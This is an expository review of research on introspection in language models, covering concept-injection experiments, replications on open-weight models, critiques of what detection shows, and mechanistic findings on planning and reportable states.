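In a behavioural study, Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained to predict the first model's behaviour. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models do not get from its outputs. However, a model could predict its answer to a question by working out the answer, without representing anything about its own state.

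### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's solution was to change the internal state while leaving the text alone, a method called concept injection. It starts with a vector for a concept such as bread. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations just before it answered, and subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words. During the test, Lindsey added this vector to the activations in one layer:

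*v* = *a*(bread) − average *a*(other words)

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where *a* stands for the recorded activations, *h* for the activations during the test, and *α* for the strength of the injection.

The experimenters told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued while the model answered. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, said that there was an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a model tends to start talking about the injected concept, and could then detect the injection from its own odd remark. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as typical "amphitheaters", and only then reported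 an injected thought about amphitheatres.

With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in only about 20 percent of trials, and even that rate is somewhat inflated because Lindsey picked the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, but that is far below 20 percent.

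The injections might have made the model more likely to answer yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it did not answer yes more often. The model might also have claimed a detection only because doing so let it mention the word. When the prompt allowed it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18 percent of 50 trials. Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 out of 100.

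In another experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that, without telling it to look for anything unusual. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the prefilled answer did not have this effect. The model's answer about its intention must therefore have depended on its earlier activations. The injection worked best in a different layer from the one in the first experiment, which suggests that the two kinds of report rely on different mechanisms.

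### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Anthropic's models are private, so other researchers repeated the first experiment on models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used 821 concepts in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9 percent of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7 percent, counting only coherent answers. Neither model gave a false alarm, though they ran only 30 trials without an injection for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

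The models were much worse at naming the concept. They named it correctly at most 14 percent of the time at any layer, and 74.8 percent of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". If Qwen had partly identified the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "mountain" for "volcano". When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it detected injections about as often but named the right concept much less, especially after injections in later layers. The injection may therefore produce most of the correct names by making the model more likely to say the word. These results support crediting the two models with sometimes noticing an injection, but not with knowing what they are thinking about.

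Lederman and Mahowald also asked harder control questions than Lindsey had. In many layers, an injected Qwen was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even in one of the better layers, at a high strength, it answered yes 29 percent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. In that layer, it still reported its own injections more often than any of these, so a tendency to say yes to strange questions explains only part of the effect. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, likewise found that yes-or-no tests partly measure a general shift towards "yes".

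In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector at one of ten marked words, or at none, and asked the model which it was, instead of asking a yes-or-no question. They scored only the first word of the answer, so the model could not infer the answer from its own output. Three small models gave the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the positions. Random vectors of the same size gave results below 10 percent. The researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so these scores do not describe concepts in general. The models were also sensitive to details of the prompt. When the ten words were labeled with digits in shuffled order, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" in only 13 percent of the trials without an injection.

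### Is noticing something odd introspection?

Singh and colleagues pointed out that in Lindsey's experiment, the trials with an injection were also the only ones in which anything was unusual. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Singh and colleagues concluded that the models may only be detecting that something is odd.

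Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change can itself be introspection, provided that the change causes the report through some internal step. They are right about the causal condition, because the text was the same with and without the injection, so the difference in the answers must have come from the activations. But Singh and colleagues' result counts against the more specific claim that the models recognise tampering with their activations, since a model can respond to tampering without being able to distinguish it from other things that produce the same response.

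Singh and colleagues also require more than a causal link between an internal state and a report of it. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would be accurate, and the internal state would cause them, but the program would not represent anything about that state. They think introspection in the strong sense requires such a representation, and that showing a model has one will ultimately take evidence about its internal organisation. The random vectors in Zou and colleagues' study make it unlikely that those models use a simple size threshold, but a more selective detector might still not meet the strong definition. How much mechanistic evidence we need before crediting a model with introspection therefore depends on how we define introspection.

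### What had to be known first

To apply the causal definition, the researcher had to understand a vector well enough to insert it and score the model's answers against it. Lindsey also injected the concept vectors with their signs reversed. At a suitable strength, the model detected these about as often as the originals, and said they were about things like "mirror", "water" or "Pennsylvania". Nobody could score those descriptions, because nobody knew what the reversed vectors meant.

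The experiment did not require knowing how the model detects an injection. Lindsey only guessed at the mechanism, and warned that it might be shallow and narrow. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Lindsey co-wrote, identified part of the mechanism in Gemma3-27B. Some features in the model's later layers promote the answer "no" by default. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, each of which slightly suppresses the "no" features. When the researchers reset the 200 strongest "no" features to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

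This work also helped rule out a simpler explanation, that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that means "yes". If one direction were responsible, then for any two concepts A and B, the vectors A − B and B − A would push the answer in opposite ways, and at most one could trigger a detection. But for pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, both vectors triggered detections 23.3 percent of the time.

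A model that fails Lindsey's test may still have the ability being tested, or be able to acquire it with little training. Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse harmful requests had also taught them to deny having thoughts. At a lower injection strength, removing the direction associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues raised detection in a Qwen model from 0.3 to 39.9 percent by adding to the prompt accurate information about how introspection might work. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small model that learned to identify injected concepts that were not used in its training.

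### What else the vector carries

One objection is that nobody knows exactly what the researchers injected. In a distributed code, a vector labelled "bread" may also carry information about food, about short common words, or about being about to answer a question, and superposition makes some overlap with unrelated features likely. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked their vectors by confirming that the one for "cat" made the model talk about cats. This shows that the vector carries the concept, but it could carry other information too. Lindsey acknowledges the problem. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that philosophers still debate what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another, such as cats rather than cat-shaped things.

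The objection does little to weaken the claim that a model noticed an injection. The researchers know that they added a vector, whatever it meant, so a report that something was there is true. The objection does more to weaken the claim that the model can name the injected concept. If the "bread" vector makes the model more likely to say "bread", the correct name is no evidence that the model recognised a thought about bread.

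Macar and colleagues found direct evidence that the extra content affects detection. They identified a direction that separates easily detected concepts from the rest, and it seems to reflect a contrast between factual knowledge and confusion more than any particular concept. When they replaced the values of easily detected concepts along this direction with those of poorly detected ones, the detection rate fell from 66.1 to 39.0 percent. Whether the model detects "bread" therefore depends partly on content that the label omits. This omission limits any explanation of why the model detects some concepts and misses others, but the injection still caused the reports.

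### Which states can a model report?

A model that notices an injected concept may still be unable to describe its own arithmetic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified directions in a model's activations that make it more likely, on average over many texts, to say a given word later. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once, and the model uses them for deliberate reasoning as well as for reports. Most of its processing takes place outside them. When the researchers suppressed these directions, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. If the two paths for addition lie outside this reportable set, which nobody seems to have tested, that would explain why Claude described the textbook method instead. A developer relying on a model's self-reports would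 therefore have to test each kind of report separately.

### Planned rhymes

Whether a model plans ahead also depends partly on how it produces its output. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that wrote the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end could have written the same line.

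Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They suppressed both features and activated one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the model's prediction for the last word only when they did it at the line break. As with concept injection, they had to know roughly what a few features stood for, but they did not need to explain how the model composes a line.

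Reasoning in steps raises the same question. Claude could name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying Texas, or by recalling a sentence that links the two cities. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it had used the intermediate step. They also found signs of a direct route from Dallas to Austin. Lying also depends on an internal state, since a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false.

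Reading Claude's rhyming couplets is enough to credit it with the ability to write them. The claim that it plans them depends on internal features at the line break, and Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or their method may have missed a plan.
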